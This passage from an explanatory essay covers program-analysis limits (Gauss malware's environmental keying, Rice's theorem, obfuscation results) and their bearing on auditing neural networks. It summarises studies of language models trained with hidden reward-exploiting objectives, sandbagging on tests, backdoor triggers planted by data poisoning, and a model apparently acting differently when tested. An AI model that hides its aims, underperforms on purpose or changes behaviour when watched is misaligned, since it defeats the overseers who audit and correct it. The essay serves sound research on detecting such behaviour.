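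How long such a search takes depends almost entirely on how easy the program name is to guess. A machine that computes 100 billion MD5 hashes per second can test roughly 10 million pairs per second. With a list of a million plausible program names and a thousand plausible Path entries, it would finish in under two minutes. If the name were instead eight random characters from a set of 100, the same machine would need about 30,000 years to test every name with the same Path entries.

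Kaspersky tried millions of combinations before asking the public for help decrypting the Gauss payload. Securelist's *Hashcat's GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker* (2012) reported that, at the end of 2012, the developer of a well-known password recovery tool released free software that searches for the key on graphics cards. In 2020, someone asked on the tool's forum what had become of the effort and apparently got no answer. There still seems to be no public report that anyone has read the payload, though someone may have done so privately.

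Other malware authors have since used the same idea, which security analysts call environmental keying. MITRE ATT&CK's *Execution Guardrails*, part of a public catalog of attackers' methods, lists malware that derives its keys from a disk's serial number, a computer's name or a user account. An incident responder with the infected computer may be able to recover such a key, while an analyst with only the file may not.

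### What the theorems rule out

Gauss is an example of a program that can defeat its analysts. Rice's theorem, from 1953, sets a general limit on program analysis. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property concerns what programs do rather than how their code looks and if some programs have it and others don't.

No tool can always determine whether a program will ever delete a file. Suppose one could. Given any program P that never deletes files, we could write a new program that runs P and deletes a file when P finishes. Checking the new program with the tool would then show whether P ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine that for every program.

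The theorem still allows people to settle the question for a particular program, as the seL4 proof did for a kernel. It also allows tools that are sometimes inconclusive, such as David and colleagues' method, which reports each branch as either impossible or undetermined.

Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to a single run of a neural network on a text of limited length. Such a network always takes the same number of steps and has a finite number of possible inputs, so someone could in principle test them all, though there are far too many to test in practice. A model that works in a loop and can write unlimited notes to itself is more like an ordinary program.

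Under the strongest possible standard for obfuscation, having the obfuscated code is no more useful than being able to run the program on inputs of one's choice. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no method can meet this standard for every program.

Their argument uses two programs that share two long secret numbers, a and b. Program A outputs b if its input is a, and otherwise outputs 0. Program B takes another program as its input, and outputs 1 if that program returns b when given a. Someone who can only send inputs to A and B will practically never guess a, so both seem to output 0 every time. Someone who has A's code can give it to B, which will output 1. This works however thoroughly the code has been scrambled, because the scrambled version of A still has to work. (The full proof combines A and B into one program.)

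This rules out an obfuscator that works perfectly on every program. It doesn't give analysts a way to read obfuscated code, and some programs can still be hidden well. A password check that stores only a hash reveals almost nothing except whether a guess is right, and Gauss's folder check works the same way.

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker standard, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that are the same size and always give the same outputs for the same inputs. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to achieve this if several widely studied cryptographic assumptions hold. De Sutter considers such methods far from ready for general use, so real malware still relies on tricks that an analyst with enough time can usually undo.

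### Complexity with and without an author

Trained networks are hard to interpret even when nobody tried to make them so. Training packs features into shared dimensions, gives neurons several functions and produces backup heads, because these either reduce training error or don't increase it. Programmers add opaque predicates to code to waste an analyst's time, but nothing in ordinary training rewards a network for doing that.

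An imperfect tool is less trustworthy when someone has built a network to hide what it does. Suppose a tool correctly describes 95 percent of a network's features, and a harmful behavior depends on three of them. If the tool's failures are unrelated to the behavior, the chance that it misses all three is 0.05^3, or about 1 in 8,000. If someone deliberately built the behavior from features the tool can't describe, it will miss all three, even though it is still 95 percent accurate overall. Researchers have also shown that people can train networks so that methods for inspecting their internals give misleading results.

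Accuracy on ordinary networks is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on networks built to hide what they do. To measure that accuracy, researchers need test networks that someone has built this way.

### Planting a behavior for others to find

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind at Anthropic, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model a secret aim of pleasing the reward models that score answers during training, including by exploiting their mistakes. They first trained it on invented documents describing such mistakes, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these mistakes. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

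Four teams that didn't know the aim then had three days to look for worrying behavior and its cause. Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data.

This is encouraging, but three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37 percent (0.37^3 is about 0.05), and all the teams examined the same model. The training data also contained the invented documents, which a hostile author would probably not hand over. And because the only model tested had a hidden aim, we can't use the result to estimate how often auditors would report a hidden aim in a model without one.

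Later tests have given mixed results:

- Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) gave the same task to an AI agent. It found the hidden aim in 13 percent of attempts, and in 42 percent when a second agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations.
- *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors that it won't admit to when asked. An AI investigator did best with tools that send a model many varied prompts. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but several that worked well when tested alone did not help the investigator much.
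- In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere included innocent models. One team trained some models to hide their abilities on certain tests, and another had to pick them out. It couldn't do so reliably. A little further training brought back the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the innocent models too, which made them look guilty.

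*AuditBench* also found that behaviors planted with invented documents were easier to detect than those planted with example conversations. Marks and colleagues relied heavily on invented documents, so their model may have been one of the easier cases. So far, these tests support the claim that a method can find some planted behaviors, but an audit that finds nothing doesn't show that a model has no hidden behaviors.

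### When a defender can recognize a trigger

Blind tests measure particular tools against particular hiding places. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) asked a more general question in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, which also comes from the Alignment Research Center. They define a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a function and an input distribution.
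2. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, makes an altered function. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger and agree with the original on all but a tiny fraction of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender has to recognize the trigger when it arrives, much as a monitor would while a model is in use, but doesn't have to find it in advance.

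If functions of this type are easy to learn from examples, the defender can usually detect a trigger by training a new function and checking whether it disagrees with the received one on the input in question. Suppose the altered function differs from the original on one input in a million. The defender runs the function it received on 10,000 random inputs and trains the new function on the answers. The chance that any of those answers is altered is at most 1 percent. If the new function is 99 percent accurate, it will very probably give the original's answer on the trigger, where the altered function gives a different one. False alarms occur on about 1 percent of inputs, because the new function is sometimes wrong.

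This argument works only if the trigger is random, because the new function is wrong on about 1 percent of inputs. An attacker who could choose the trigger freely might be able to pick one of those inputs.

With unlimited computing power, whether a defense exists depends on how flexible the functions are, as measured by their VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs on which the functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "yes if the number is above t" have a VC dimension of 1, because no choice of t gives yes for 3 and no for 5. A defense exists, roughly, when the altered fraction is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

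Defense can be harder when the defender has only realistic computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that if indistinguishability obfuscation and related cryptographic tools exist, no efficient defense works for all programs of reasonable size. The attacker can scramble the original and altered functions so that the defender can't tell them apart, even when given the trigger.

Some functions, such as decision trees, fall in between because they are hard to learn but easy to defend. A decision tree checks bits of its input one at a time until it reaches an answer. Suppose the inputs are random strings of bits, the original tree checks at most 10 bits, and the altered tree checks d bits before answering on the trigger. At least one input in 2^(10 + d) follows the trigger's path through both trees, and the trees disagree on all of these inputs. If they disagree on at most one input in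 2^40, then d must be at least 30. The defender can therefore count the bits the tree checks and flag the input if there are 30 or more.

A similar defense works for much larger decision trees, which nobody knows how to learn efficiently from random examples. In this small case, looking at how a function reaches its answer succeeds where learning from its behavior might not. Nobody has shown whether trained networks are more like decision trees or scrambled programs.

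### Networks with no hostile author

Most networks come from developers who want them to work and have no reason to hide anything in them, so it is reasonable to object that treating every model as malware wastes effort. For example, an engineer who wants to know why a model's summaries get a surname wrong doesn't need to consider sabotage.

A network can contain something hidden even if its developers are honest, because they train language models on huge amounts of text that strangers wrote. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used about 250 malicious documents to plant a trigger in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the larger models needed no more documents than the smaller ones. The trigger only made the models produce harmless gibberish, but their developers would have had little reason to notice it.

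Training can also unintentionally produce behavior that depends on whether the model is being tested, as seems to have happened with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. Jacob Hilton and Mark Xu, who helped develop the theory of the game above, study backdoors partly for this reason. They treat the attacker as a stand-in for a training process that might produce a model that behaves well until a rare situation arises.

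Developers can unintentionally create a similar problem when they use an inspection tool to select models. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate models have a serious fault, and the tool detects 90 percent of faulty models. After the developers discard the 18 it flags, two of the remaining 82 are faulty. That is a big improvement, but the tool can't detect the fault in those two models, so running it again will flag nothing and provide no new information.

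There is a good case for testing as if someone had hidden something, at least before making a claim about safety. Researchers can't assume an attacker with unlimited skill, because no explanation of a large network would hold up under that assumption. It is more practical to state what the assumed attacker could change, which inspection tools they knew about, and whether they chose the trigger. Researchers can then plant behaviors under those conditions and report how many the method missed.
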